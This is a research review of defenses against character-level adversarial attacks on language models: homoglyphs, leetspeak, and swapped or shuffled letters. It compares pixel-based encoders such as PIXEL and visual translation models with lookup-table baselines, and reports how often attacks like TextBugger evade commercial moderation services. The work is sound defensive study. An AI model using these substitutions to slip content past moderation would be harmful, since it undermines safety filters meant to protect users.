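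With at most 20% of characters altered, TextBugger succeeded on 60% of film reviews against ordinary BERT. Adding the graph cut this to 50%, and training on altered texts cut it to 48%. Using both lowered it to 19–29%, depending on how the system combined the features. Visual embeddings and adversarial training had also worked best together in VELMo.

There is little evidence that anyone deployed TextShield. Li and colleagues, some of whom worked at Alibaba, wrote in 2020 that they were integrating it with GreenNet, the company's moderation service. But they reported no results from live use, and in the same paper they discussed deployment as a future step and planned to compress the system to save computation. They did show that existing moderation services were vulnerable, since the TextBugger attack succeeded on 81% to 94% of texts against the services of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease.

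### Fixed letter shapes in translation

In *Word Shape Matters*, Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020) used letter shapes in machine translation without a learned encoder. They drew each character in Times New Roman on a small grid, where 15 by 15 pixels, for example, would give 225 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of pixels that vary most across characters, and kept 128 of them as a fixed embedding. Because this step only rescales and adds pixel values, the embedding retains much of raw pixels' sensitivity to shifts in a character's position.

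The tests used common misspellings and random edits, not homoglyphs. The random edits deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped characters. Each cell gives the translation score (higher is better), first with ordinary embeddings and then with visual ones.

| Translation into English from | Clean text | Common misspellings | Heaviest random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 57.4 → 57.1 | 28.9 → 33.1 | 41.6 → 44.0 |
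| German | 55.5 → 46.5 | 26.8 → 29.6 | 28.5 → 31.4 |
| Czech | 46.3 → 38.9 | 30.8 → 32.9 | 39.8 → 36.0 |

Visual embeddings helped with misspellings in all three languages, but they sharply lowered scores on clean German and Czech text. Combining them with adversarial training gave erratic results. On clean French text, adding visual embeddings raised the score by 15 points for a model trained on deletions but lowered it by almost 12 for one trained on insertions. Some visual models scored higher when the random edits became more frequent, which is hard to explain.

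These results provide little evidence about homoglyphs. Deleting or swapping letters doesn't replace them with look-alikes, so similarity between shapes can't directly account for the gains. The visual models also needed more passes through the training data. Capital letters are another weakness, because "Banana" and "banana" start with different shapes even though readers treat them as the same word.

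### BERT-Defense repairs the text first

Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, left the model that reads the text alone and tried to restore the original sentence. Unlike rule-based recovery, BERT-Defense keeps several candidate words in play until it has used the context:

1. It counts the edits needed to turn each altered word into entries from BERT's vocabulary, and converts these distances into probabilities. Fewer edits mean a higher probability.
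2. It hides one word at a time and has BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence. Where a neighboring word is still uncertain, BERT receives an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.
3. If there are several ways to divide the text into words, GPT, an early OpenAI language model, helps to choose the most fluent result.

The second step combines two sources of evidence:

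P(word | spelling, context) ∝ P(word | spelling) · P(word | context)

Suppose the spelling gives "talking" a probability of 0.5 and "walking" 0.4, but the sentence is about a man and a dog, so BERT gives "talking" 0.01 and "walking" 0.3. The products are 0.005 and 0.12, so "walking" has the higher score.

A second version also makes it cheaper to swap a character for a look-alike. It crops the images of 30,000 characters and compares each with letters and digits at five sizes and in eight orientations. If S is the best share of matching black pixels, the swap costs

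cost = max(0, min(1, 3 · (0.8 − S)))

A match of 80% or more counts as no edit, and one below about 47% counts as a full edit. The method handles changes in size and position by trying many versions of each letter, and it needs no training.

Keller and colleagues tested both versions on 400 sentences in which VIPER, using DCES, replaced each character with probability 0.3. An ordinary spellchecker left an average of 8.5 character errors per sentence, the basic version left 5.0, and the version that compared character shapes left 2.3. That last version also had rules for other attacks, such as shuffled letters, but the shape comparison is the most likely source of the improvement. Across nine kinds of attack, this version did about as well as people recruited online.

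The method is slow, taking 8 seconds per sentence on a 2017 graphics card, or 10,800 sentences a day. It also introduced a few errors into clean text, and its mistakes can be hard for a moderation system to detect because they often read fluently. For example, it turned a badly garbled headline about China giving US regulators access into "haine gave us regulators space". The experiments measured only how well the method restored sentences, so they don't show whether it would protect a classifier better than TextShield does.

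Researchers have continued to work on repairing altered text. *BitAbuse* (2025) presents a dataset of visually altered phishing messages and compares three ways to restore them: a table of look-alikes, OCR on single characters, and a character-level BERT trained for the task.

### No attacker used the encoder itself

Of the four systems, TextShield was tested against the most capable attacker. TextBugger attacked the correction model and the classifier as one unit, using the classifier's confidence to guide its choices and making about 60 queries per text. But it had no access to g-CNN, and Li and colleagues left attacks with full knowledge of the system to future work.

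The other tests were easier. Liu, Jiang and Wu chose random look-alikes without reference to their encoder, and Wang, Zhang and Xing used ordinary errors. Keller and colleagues deliberately avoided an attack based on the same pixel similarity as their defense.

The adaptive attack that VELMo was never tested against would be possible here too, because g-CNN also places some recognizable look-alikes, such as 微 and 薇, far apart.

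### Single-character encoders in 2025 and 2026

The best-controlled test of a learned glyph encoder against homoglyphs came from speech technology. In *Pixel-KWS*, Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects a user's typed keyword in speech. It draws each letter as a 16 by 16 pixel image, which three convolutional layers and a projection turn into 64 numbers. Further layers combine the letters into one vector for the keyword, which the system compares with a vector for the audio. A second system differed only in looking up a learned embedding for each character instead of encoding its image.

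The table gives equal error rates, measured at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common, on a test with similar-sounding keywords. Random guessing would give 50%. In the altered versions, the researchers replaced every letter that appeared on a short list of substitutions.

| Typed keyword | Looked-up embeddings | Glyph encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Homoglyphs (67% of characters) | 40.9% | 20.8% |
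| Leetspeak (42% of characters) | 36.0% | 31.7% |

The encoder halved the error rate under homoglyphs without adversarial training and without increasing errors on clean text. On an easier test with dissimilar keywords, the homoglyph error rate was 2.7%, compared with 25.7% for looked-up embeddings. The gain on leetspeak was small, as one would expect from a method that relies on shape. However, the attack used only ten fixed homoglyph substitutions, which a ten-entry lookup table would have undone completely, although the encoder has the advantage of not needing such a list.

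*Pixel-TTS* (2026), a text-to-speech system from an overlapping team, also reports better robustness to altered characters than ordinary text embeddings.

In language modeling, character images no longer seem to reduce accuracy, at least in Chinese. In *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling*, Xiang and Guan (2026) trained models to predict the next character from 8 by 8 pixel images. The visual models learned faster at first and ended about as accurate as those with ordinary embeddings (39.2% against 39.1%), but used 7% to 16% more computation. Early in training, they also chose correctly in six of eight tests with near-identical pairs such as 土 and 士, compared with three for the ordinary model. The experiments included cropped characters but no homoglyph attacks.

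*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) returns to the fixed approach of *Word Shape Matters* but draws whole tokens instead of single characters. This loses much of the protection against homoglyphs because the tokenizer still works from codepoints.

The moderation problem that TextShield addressed remains unsolved. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts with split characters or look-alike parts from other scripts. Annotators identified 99% of the altered characters, even without context. On the altered posts, the models repeated only 76% of the correct verdicts they had given on the originals, and the share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6 percentage points.

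Split characters are especially hard for an encoder that processes one character at a time. A reader sees 火乍 as a slightly wide 炸, but the encoder receives two images, neither of which looks like the original. *One Image, No Tokens* (2026) draws a whole Chinese text as one image, which keeps the two halves side by side.

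## Translation from rendered text, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Salesky, Etter and Post built a system that translates from images of whole sentences. It cuts each image into slices without regard to letter boundaries, so a slice can hold parts of several letters, whereas the glyph encoders of 2020 processed one character image at a time. The translation model works from these slices alone, with no source vocabulary and no unknown symbols.

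### From sentence to slices

The software first draws the raw sentence as one line of text in a grayscale image, using Google's Noto fonts. The image's height depends on the font and type size, and its width depends on the length of the sentence. In the first version of the paper, Salesky and colleagues used 8-point type, which gave images 23 pixels high.

A window w pixels wide then moves along the image in steps of s pixels (the stride) and copies out a slice of the full height at each step. If the image is L pixels wide, the number of slices is roughly

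n ≈ L / s

The window width hardly affects this number, but it determines how much text each slice contains and how much neighboring slices overlap. With w = 20 and s = 5, for example, each column of pixels appears in about four slices. The window must be at least as wide as the stride, or the slices would leave out the text between them.

Each slice passes through one convolutional block, which slides a 3 by 3 filter over the pixels, rescales the results and sets negative values to zero:

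yᵢⱼ = max(0, norm(Σ kₐᵦ · xᵢ₊ₐ,ⱼ₊ᵦ))

Here x is the slice, k holds the filter's nine learned weights, a and β run from −1 to 1, and "norm" is batch normalization, which keeps the values in a similar range throughout training. The output is the same size as the slice, so a slice of 23 by 20 pixels produces 460 values. A learned linear projection then turns these values into an embedding of the same length as a subword embedding.

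The rest of the model is an ordinary Transformer, the standard architecture for translation. Its encoder processes the sequence of slice embeddings, and its decoder produces the English translation from a vocabulary of 10,000 subwords. Training adjusts the filter, the projection and the Transformer together, using only the correct translations as feedback, with no labels for the letters in a slice. The image-processing part has about 200,000 parameters, less than 1% of the model, according to Salesky (2024) in the talk *Translation and Language Modeling with Pixels*.

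The projection has a separate set of weights for each pixel position, much as VELMo's input did, so a shifted letter produces different numbers. Sliding windows probably reduce this problem because they cut the text at arbitrary points, so the same letter appears at many horizontal positions during training and the model has to learn to handle all of them.

Drawing whole sentences also avoids errors caused by drawing characters separately. Salesky explains in *Looking beyond Unicode for Open-Vocabulary Text Representations* that Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbors, and that vowel marks land in the wrong place if the software draws them alone. Drawing whole sentences also removes the need to decide where words begin and end, which many writing systems don't mark.

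### Accuracy and cost on clean text

The main experiments used transcripts of TED talks, with about 200,000 training sentences for each of seven languages. Salesky and colleagues tuned the subword models carefully, and these scored about 2 BLEU points above earlier work on the same data. The visual models came close:

| Translation into English from | Subwords | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 |
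| Chinese | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| French | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| German | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| Japanese | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 |

Each score comes from the best of several settings. The researchers tried about ten vocabularies for the subword models and at least 20 combinations of window and stride for the visual ones, so the comparison may slightly favor the visual models.

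Matt Post, one of the three authors, described the project in *Visual text representations* as early work and named larger datasets as the most obvious open question. The final version of the paper adds results on two larger datasets. With 4.9 million German sentence pairs, the best visual model scored 32.9 and the subword model 33.9, whereas the visual model had led on the TED data. With 8.7 million Chinese pairs, the visual model scored 21.3 and the subword model 20.2. Both of these visual models omitted the convolutional block and projected the pixels directly, although the block had helped in every language on the small datasets. Using seven blocks, as in a typical OCR system, took five times as long to train as using one and gave worse results in every language, which suggests that reading uniform, computer-drawn text needs little image processing.

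Training time depends mostly on the stride, because a shorter stride produces more slices.

| Input | Units per German sentence | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 32 | 1.0× |
| Characters | 104 | 2.3× |
| Slices, stride 20 | 33 | 1.2× |
| Slices, stride 15 | 44 | 1.4× |
| Slices, stride 10 | 66 | 2.0× |
| Slices, stride 5 | 131 | 3.9× |

Shorter strides usually give better translations. The best German score came from a stride of 5, although a stride of 10 reached 34.8 in about half the time. The true times are probably a little longer than the table suggests. The same figures appear in the first version of the paper, which used only 8-point type, but the TED scores above come from larger type, which makes wider images. At 10 points, the same stride should give about a quarter more slices.

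Once trained, the models translate about as fast as subword models, and drawing the text takes a fraction of a second. Storage can be a bigger problem, since saved images take about 400 times as much disk space as text, according to Salesky's 2024 talk. It is therefore preferable to draw the images during training.

Training was also less stable. In the main tuning experiments on TED data, 13 of the 140 visual models scored below 1 BLEU, meaning they had learned almost nothing. Ten used the shortest stride. The failures followed no obvious pattern. With a stride of 5, for instance, a window of 20 pixels gave the best German model, but a window of 25 gave one that scored 0.5 BLEU. Salesky and colleagues report that larger batches (more text per training step) generally help, and that character-level models have similar trouble.

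### Look-alikes, vowel marks and leetspeak

To test robustness, Salesky and colleagues altered the TED test sentences in five ways. They replaced Cyrillic letters in the Russian sentences with similar-looking Latin ones, added vowel marks to the Arabic, and wrote the French and German in leetspeak. In five languages, they swapped two adjacent letters in a word or shuffled all but its first and last letters. None of the models had trained on altered text.

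The perturbation rate p applies to whole words here, so at p = 1.0 the perturbation alters every word it can. The table shows BLEU on clean text and at p = 1.0.

| Alteration | Language | Subwords | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin look-alikes | Russian | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 |
| Vowel marks | Arabic | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 |
| Leetspeak | French | 36.7 → 0.3 | 36.2 → 0.7 |
| Leetspeak | German | 33.6 → 0.7 | 35.1 → 1.2 |
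| Swapped letters | German | 33.6 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 25.9 |
| Swapped letters | Arabic | 32.1 → 2.3 | 31.6 → 9.3 |
| Shuffled letters | German | 33.6 → 6.5 | 35.1 → 16.9 |

On Russian look-alikes, the subword model had a relative loss of 94% and the visual model 12%. The visual model's design makes it robust to exact homoglyphs. If two strings produce the same image, the model receives the same input and must give the same translation, regardless of what it has learned about look-alikes. This holds only if the font draws both letters identically and gives them the same width. If the widths differ, everything to the right of the replaced letter shifts, and the windows cut it at different points.

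Much of the visual model's 3-point loss probably came from replacements that only roughly matched the original letters, since exact matches should have caused no loss. In the test sentence about technology, "Я расскажу вам" became "R рaccкaжу вaM", with Я replaced by R, which is closer to its mirror image, and small м replaced by capital M.

Arabic vowel marks are the closest parallel in these tests to VIPER's accents, because they add marks to letters without otherwise changing them. Everyday Arabic usually omits them, so the subword model splits words that include them into unfamiliar pieces. For a sentence whose correct translation is "I'm Canadian, and I'm the youngest of seven kids", the subword model produced "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug." The visual model made only one error, referring to sisters instead of kids. According to Salesky, the vowel marks and the Russian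 look-alikes changed at most 5% of the pixels.

Both models failed on leetspeak because it changes the image as well as the codepoints. A Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a, but a 3 in place of an e is visibly a different character with its own meaning. In a French sentence about a 70-year-old man who wants a new hip, "70 ans" became "70 an5" and "une nouvelle hanche" became "un3 nouvelle h4nche". The subword model's translation begins "A 75-year-old man wants a third new hip". Neither model's training data included leetspeak, so neither could have learned its conventions.

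The visual model did translate this sentence correctly, because only some of its words were altered. At low rates of alteration, its advantage on leetspeak reached 7 BLEU, but the advantage shrank as less intact context remained. Salesky and colleagues point out that putting an OCR system in front of a subword model would not solve the problem either, since perfect OCR would return the digits.

Gains on text with naturally occurring errors were much smaller. The first version of the paper includes results on Russian patent abstracts in which 3% of characters were outside the Cyrillic range. Some of these were in chemical formulas, but many were Latin look-alikes that OCR errors had put into Russian words. The visual model scored 10.5, a character-level model 10.3 and the subword model 9.9. All three had trained on TED talks, so patent vocabulary was probably a greater obstacle than the look-alikes.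 On Reddit comments, the visual model beat the subword model 20.4 to 18.2 in German but did slightly worse in French and Japanese. In a talk on the final version, Salesky describes the visual models as better than subword models on natural noise and about equal to character-level models.

### Do the images cause the robustness?

The visual model differs from the subword model in that it uses images and cuts the text into overlapping windows. To separate the effects of these differences, Salesky and colleagues trained a third model on overlapping groups of three characters, without images. It receives "this is" as "thi", "his", "is " and so on, and looks up a learned embedding for each group. A 30-pixel window holds about three characters in 10-point type.

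The table gives BLEU on clean text and after swaps in half of the words.

| Model | Arabic | French | German | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 31.6 → 21.7 | 36.2 → 28.4 | 35.1 → 29.4 | 16.6 → 11.5 | 25.0 → 18.3 |
| Three-character groups | 31.5 → 11.2 | 36.4 → 11.9 | 34.6 → 10.8 | 1.3 → 1.1 | 24.6 → 9.5 |
| Subwords | 32.1 → 12.4 | 36.7 → 13.3 | 33.6 → 13.1 | 17.0 → 10.8 | 25.4 → 11.1 |

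In German, overlapping windows seem to explain most of the visual model's lead on clean text, because the three-character model, which uses no images, scored almost as well. But they don't explain its robustness, because the three-character model did worse than the subword model under swaps in every language. The three-character model also failed almost completely on clean Korean and Japanese, and scored only 5.5 on Chinese, because these languages have so many different three-character groups that most are too rare to learn.

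The difference probably arises because similar inputs share features as images but not as vocabulary entries. "lan" and "lna" are separate entries with unrelated embeddings, while their images contain the same strokes in a slightly different order. Subwords have the same weakness as character groups. When every German word contained a swap, the subword model needed 2.25 times as many tokens, most of them single characters that it had rarely seen in such contexts.

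The ablation removes the images, the fixed vocabulary and the embedding lookup together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also used swaps rather than homoglyphs, though the result for homoglyphs is easy to predict. One lookalike letter from another script in the middle of a word would corrupt all three groups that contain it but change the image little or not at all.

### BPE-dropout and a spellchecker

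Salesky and colleagues also compared the visual model with two simpler ways of making subword models more robust. One is BPE-dropout, a training technique for models that use byte-pair encoding. Each time a word comes up in training, the tokenizer randomly skips some of the usual merges, each with a probability of 10% in this study. The model therefore receives "hello" whole on some passes and in various pieces on others, and learns to use small fragments that would otherwise rarely appear. At test time, the tokenizer works normally.

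On clean text, BPE-dropout beat the visual model in all seven languages, scoring 36.7 in German, 38.1 in French and 26.7 in Russian. It was also ahead at p = 0.1 on both Russian look-alikes and Arabic vowel marks. At higher rates, it kept losing accuracy while the visual model lost little or none. BPE-dropout hardly helped on leetspeak, and on Korean swaps it did about as well as the visual model.

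BPE-dropout is the better choice for text with occasional stray characters. But an attacker who wants to hide an insult or a product name can alter just that word. The rate of altered characters across the whole text then stays low, even though every important word is damaged. BLEU can't measure this damage because it averages over all the words in the test set.

The other comparison put Google Docs' spellchecker in front of both models, on text altered at p = 1.0. Its effect varied enormously:

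| Alteration | Subwords, without → with spellchecker | Visual, without → with spellchecker |
|---|---|---|
| French swaps | 2.4 → 23.8 | 22.0 → 29.1 |
| German swaps | 1.9 → 1.9 | 25.9 → 14.1 |
| Russian look-alikes | 1.6 → 2.1 | 22.0 → 20.4 |
| Arabic vowel marks | 1.7 → 2.1 | 25.2 → 25.3 |
| French leetspeak | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 0.7 |

The spellchecker repaired French typing errors well but lowered the visual model's German score by 12 points, presumably by replacing damaged words with the wrong real words. It had little effect on the Russian look-alikes. Salesky and colleagues conclude that normalization can't be expected to handle every kind of noise, since different kinds can occur in any combination.

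### The baseline nobody ran

A spellchecker is a weak test of normalization for homoglyphs, because it is designed to correct human spelling and typing errors. The 2021 paper doesn't include the obvious alternative, a table that maps each Latin look-alike back to its Cyrillic original. Salesky's 2024 talk lists text normalization among the questions audiences are likely to ask.

For the Russian test, such a table would probably have beaten the visual model, because the researchers made the alterations from a fixed list of substitutions, and reversing that list would undo nearly all of them. Applied to "R рaccкaжу вaM", it restores every letter and gets only the case of the last one wrong. The subword model would then receive almost clean text and should score close to its usual 25.4, compared with 22.0 for the visual model. With BPE-dropout, it might approach 26.7. The main risk is that the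 table would also alter genuine Latin words in Russian text, such as brand names, unless the program changes only words that mix alphabets.

Arabic vowel marks are even easier to remove because they have their own Unicode codepoints. A program can delete them, which returns the text to roughly the form the subword model was trained on.

The 2021 results therefore show that a visual model can withstand look-alikes without anyone listing them in advance, but not that it does so better than a list would. The case for the visual model is strongest for alterations that a list can't reverse, such as swapped letters, and for look-alikes that the defender hasn't thought of. One model handled all of these with no special preparation, but it took longer to train and, in six of the seven languages, scored slightly lower on clean text.

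Salesky and colleagues also left out two harder comparisons. They did not train any model on altered text, although adversarial training had been essential to the best results with VELMo. They also altered text at random instead of searching for characters that people can read but the slices misrepresent. In 2023, other researchers attacked models that process rendered text.

### One model for 59 languages

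Two of the authors returned to the method with new colleagues two years later. In *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer*, Salesky, Verma and colleagues (2023) trained models that each translated many languages into English. They wanted to avoid having to divide a shared vocabulary's limited number of entries among all the languages it covers.

For every language, the new system draws 10-point text and cuts it into slices 24 pixels square, with a stride of 12. Each slice holds about three Latin letters. The overlap is still important, since removing it lowered scores by about 10%, while removing the convolutional block lowered them by only 3%. New drawing software can switch fonts in the middle of a sentence when the main one lacks a character. This is necessary for text that mixes scripts, but a look-alike drawn in a second font may no longer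 match the original exactly.

The 2021 architecture was unstable when trained on several languages at once. The researchers stabilized it by giving the encoder more layers and the decoder fewer. With the same number of parameters, changing from six encoder and six decoder layers to nine encoder and three decoder layers raised the average score from 18.5 to 21.3. Their final model has twelve encoder layers and three decoder layers.

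| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Subwords | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 languages | 1.2 million | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| 59 languages | 5.1 million | 23.8 | 28.4 |

The visual model for seven languages was also larger than the subword model, with 87 million parameters against 55 million, but subword models of that size did worse than the smaller one. The two models for 59 languages were nearly equal in size, and the visual model did better in all but two languages, Bengali and Tamil, whose scripts had only about 5,000 training sentences each.

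Most of the improvement seems to come from transfer between languages that share a script. Each training step updated an average of only about 3% of the subword embeddings, but all of the weights that process images. Belarusian had just 4,509 sentences of its own, but its score rose from 19.2 to 28.5 because the model could draw on more than 600,000 sentences in other languages written in Cyrillic. Across languages, gains correlated strongly with the amount of data in the same script (0.70), but not clearly with the amount in the language itself.

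A possible drawback of visual defenses is that a model that treats look-alikes as the same has to rely on context when they mean different things, as with the Russian word "сор" (litter) and the identical-looking English word "cop". If such overlaps caused serious confusion, training on several scripts together should have reduced accuracy in some languages. In the seven-language experiment, joint training improved the visual model in every language compared with separately trained models, while it made the subword model worse in two.

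Pixel input protects against Cyrillic letters in an English word because the model has already learned their shapes as Latin letters. For a new script, the model still needs examples, though fewer than a subword model does. When Salesky and colleagues adapted the seven-language models to Hebrew, which neither had been trained on, the visual model scored on average 30% higher than a subword model with 5,000 new vocabulary entries. PIXEL, a language model published around the same time, also adapts to new scripts without a new vocabulary. In *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues later added an image encoder to existing language models for similar reasons.

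The large gains on 59 languages may depend on how unevenly the data was spread across them. In her 2024 talk, Salesky reported that visual and subword models performed about equally on a much larger dataset of 50 million sentence pairs from 11 Indian languages. She also said the visual model took about 1.4 times as long to train as a comparable subword model.

The 2023 paper did not repeat the noise experiments, so the evidence on homoglyphs still comes from small models that each translate one language. It mentions look-alikes only in its ethics statement, which notes that people replace characters, such as O with 0, to get past spam filters, hate-speech detection and censorship. A model that works from images may make these substitutions less effective, which would help both moderators and censors.

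## PIXEL, a language model pretrained on images of text

The translation models of 2021 and 2023 learned to read images of text from scratch, and only for translation. Most language software builds on a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of unlabeled text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labeled examples of their task. Google's BERT, released in 2018, popularized this approach. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) introduced PIXEL, a similar model that takes images of text instead of tokens. They trained it on almost the same text as BERT and compared how the two models handled look-alike characters.

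### Learning by redrawing hidden text

PIXEL's software draws a text as a single line in a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide, then cuts the strip into 529 square patches. Each patch holds about two Latin letters. The patches don't overlap, unlike the slices in the translation models, and their edges can cut through a letter. A black patch marks the end of the text, and the model ignores the empty patches after it. At this length, PIXEL uses about as much memory as BERT does for its longest inputs.

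Each patch has 16 by 16 pixels in three color channels, which makes 768 numbers. A learned linear projection turns them into an embedding, and the model adds information about the patch's position. Pretraining then works like a fill-in-the-blanks exercise:

1. The program hides 25% of the patches, in runs of one to six. The average run is 3.1 patches long, enough to cover a short word. If the program hid single patches, the model could often succeed by completing half-visible letters, which takes little knowledge of English.
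2. A 12-layer Transformer, the encoder, processes the 396 or so patches that remain visible.
3. A smaller Transformer, the decoder, receives the encoder's output with placeholders in the gaps and predicts the pixels of the hidden patches.

Training minimizes the difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones:

loss = (1/|Q|) · Σ ‖norm(xᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

The sum runs over Q, the hidden patches that contain text. xᵢ is the real patch, oᵢ is the prediction, and "norm" subtracts the patch's average brightness and divides by the standard deviation.

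BERT also learns by filling gaps, but it picks from a vocabulary and can assign a probability to each of several candidate words. PIXEL has no vocabulary. When several words would fit a gap, it sometimes draws them on top of one another as a blur, probably because a blend has a lower expected error than a sharp guess that may be wrong.

Pretraining used 3.1 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and took eight days on eight high-end graphics processors. To use the model, developers discard the decoder and attach a small classifier to the encoder. The encoder has 86 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. PIXEL can classify text but can't write it, because it has no way to turn pixels back into words.

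Drawing the text adds little computation. On a desktop computer, Rust and colleagues drew about 3,900 lines of English Wikipedia per second. BERT's fast tokenizer processed 4,800 lines per second one at a time and 19,100 per second in a batch. English text also produces slightly more image patches than BERT tokens.

### The look-alike test

Rust and colleagues tested robustness with Eger and Benz's collection of character-level attacks, replacing its visual attack with one that uses characters from Unicode's confusables table. They applied the attacks to tagging and to language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested three levels of perturbation, set by the proportion of words altered.

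With look-alike characters in the text, PIXEL's tagging accuracy stayed above 92%, compared with 96.7% on clean text, a relative loss of less than 5%. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 38%, a relative loss of about 61%.

In language inference, both models lost accuracy as the attack rate increased, and BERT lost more at high rates. BERT may still be more accurate under attack, because it starts well ahead. On clean text from MNLI, another dataset for the same task, BERT scores 84.0% and PIXEL 78.1%. The curves come from a single training run per model, and Rust and colleagues report that some of PIXEL's language inference runs failed to learn at all until the researchers adjusted the training settings.

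The layout of the text may explain part of the difference between the tasks. For tagging, the software starts each word at the edge of a new patch, so a slightly wide look-alike disturbs only its own word. For language inference, the words run continuously, so a wide character shifts everything after it, as in the translation models.

### Both models had practiced on the attack

Rust and colleagues applied the attacks during fine-tuning as well as in the test, so both models had a form of adversarial training. PIXEL can learn to read look-alikes when its labeled examples contain them. The experiment did not test whether PIXEL would read them after fine-tuning on clean text alone, and the researchers caution that its robustness may depend on fine-tuning. The training and test characters also came from the same table, so fine-tuning had probably included many of the test characters. In 2020,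 Liu, Jiang and Wu had kept the two sets apart to rule this out.

BERT gained little from the same training, most likely because its tokenizer replaces a whole word with an "unknown" marker if it has no piece for one of the characters. Training can't teach a model to distinguish words that it receives as the same marker.

Two other results fit this explanation. The remaining attacks, such as shuffled letters, missing vowels and keyboard slips, use ordinary letters, and most of them hardly affected either model's tagging. After fine-tuning on Coptic, an Egyptian language with its own alphabet, BERT tagged only 26.5% of the words correctly, and 94% of the tokens were unknown to it. PIXEL tagged 96.0% correctly, although it too had been pretrained almost entirely on English.

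Suppose 80% of words were altered at the highest rate, as in the paper's illustrated examples. If BERT tagged the other 20% as accurately as usual, those words account for about 19 of its 38 percentage points of accuracy. By this rough estimate, it tagged fewer than a quarter of the altered words correctly.

The test is therefore strong evidence against a fixed vocabulary with an "unknown" marker, but weaker evidence for reading text as images. A byte-level model has no such marker and might have learned the substitutions from the same examples. A lookup table might have done even better, because the attack took its characters from Unicode's confusables table, and applying that table to the text before giving it to BERT would have undone most of the changes. Like the 2021 Russian translation test, the experiment lacks this baseline.

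### Tagging text made of pictures

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that tagging was too easy a task for this purpose. Rust and colleagues fine-tuned and tested PIXEL on text in three fonts: the sans-serif font from pretraining, a similar font with serifs, and Journal Dingbats 1, which replaces every letter with a small picture of an object or animal.

| Task | Pretraining font | Serif font | Pictures |
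|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 96.7 | 95.9 | 93.9 |
| Parsing (finding how words depend on each other) | 90.6 | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.6 | 84.2 | 72.9 |

The parsing score of 90.6 is probably a mistake, because it equals BERT's score in the main results, where PIXEL scores 88.7. If 88.7 is correct, the serif font lowered the score by 0.6 points instead of 2.5.

PIXEL tagged the pictures with 93.9% accuracy, although they look nothing like letters, so it must have learned most of what it needed during fine-tuning. *Pixology* (Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for ViT-MAE, a model with nearly the same design that was pretrained on photographs instead of text. After fine-tuning on images of English text, ViT-MAE tagged words with 93% accuracy.

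A score above 92% on look-alikes therefore doesn't prove that PIXEL recognized familiar letters in unfamiliar characters. Look-alikes are harder to learn from scratch than the picture font, because the confusables table offers many substitutes for each letter, while the picture font always uses the same picture. Visual similarity between the substitutes probably helped PIXEL, but the test doesn't measure how much.

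Sentiment would have been a more demanding test, since it depends more on what the model learned in pretraining. Switching to a serif font lowered the score by 5 points, even though PIXEL had been fine-tuned on that font. Rust and colleagues also warn that, without fine-tuning, PIXEL can perform poorly on text rendered differently from its pretraining text. In that case they recommend using the same rendering program as in pretraining, because two programs produced slightly different images from the same font.

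A defender who renders the text can use one program and one main font, but an attacker can still partly influence the typeface by choosing rare characters that the program has to take from a second font. Robustness figures for pixel-based models hold only for particular fonts. *MIXAR* (2026), which describes a later model that also generates text as pixels, states that its look-alike results use glyphs from the fonts supplied with the model.

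### The price on clean text

PIXEL is close to BERT in grammatical analysis of English but further behind on tasks that depend on meaning. It trails by 0.5 points in part-of-speech tagging and 1.9 in parsing, but by almost 7 in answering questions about a passage (81.4 against 88.2). On GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that includes sentiment and language inference, it averages 74.1, compared with 80.0 for BERT.

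PIXEL trails BERT most in judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. It scores 38.4 against BERT's 60.3, on a correlation scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Short function words and word endings often decide whether a sentence is acceptable, so the model has to read all of it accurately. PIXEL also falls further behind BERT in parsing when the related words are far apart.

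### Why PIXEL takes longer to get to meaning

Tatariya and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers that predict one kind of information from the output of a single layer. If a probe can predict from layer 5's output whether a sentence's main verb is in the past tense, that layer contains the information in an accessible form.

In its lowest layers, PIXEL did about as well as ViT-MAE, the model trained on photographs. Its scores then rose from layer to layer as it picked up linguistic information. Its syntax scores peaked at layer 9 of 12, later than BERT's. On the hardest probes, such as detecting swapped clauses, PIXEL stayed far below BERT in every layer.

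BERT has a separate embedding for each token, so its input already identifies the words. PIXEL has to identify words from image patches, which can divide the same word differently each time it appears. Tatariya and colleagues give the example of "cool", which the patch edges cut one way when it stands alone and another way in a sentence. PIXEL needs several layers to recognize both versions as the same word, which leaves fewer layers for interpreting the sentence.

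Probes show that a layer contains some information, but the model may not use it. Where the information appears still explains PIXEL's scores, since tagging needs little beyond the early layers and GLUE needs information that appears in the later ones.

### Two letters per patch

If the problem is that the same word can be cut into different patches, a more regular layout should help. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) counted patches in 100,000 stretches of Wikipedia text. The ten most common were all versions of "the" or part of it, cut at slightly different points. PIXEL had to learn each version separately.

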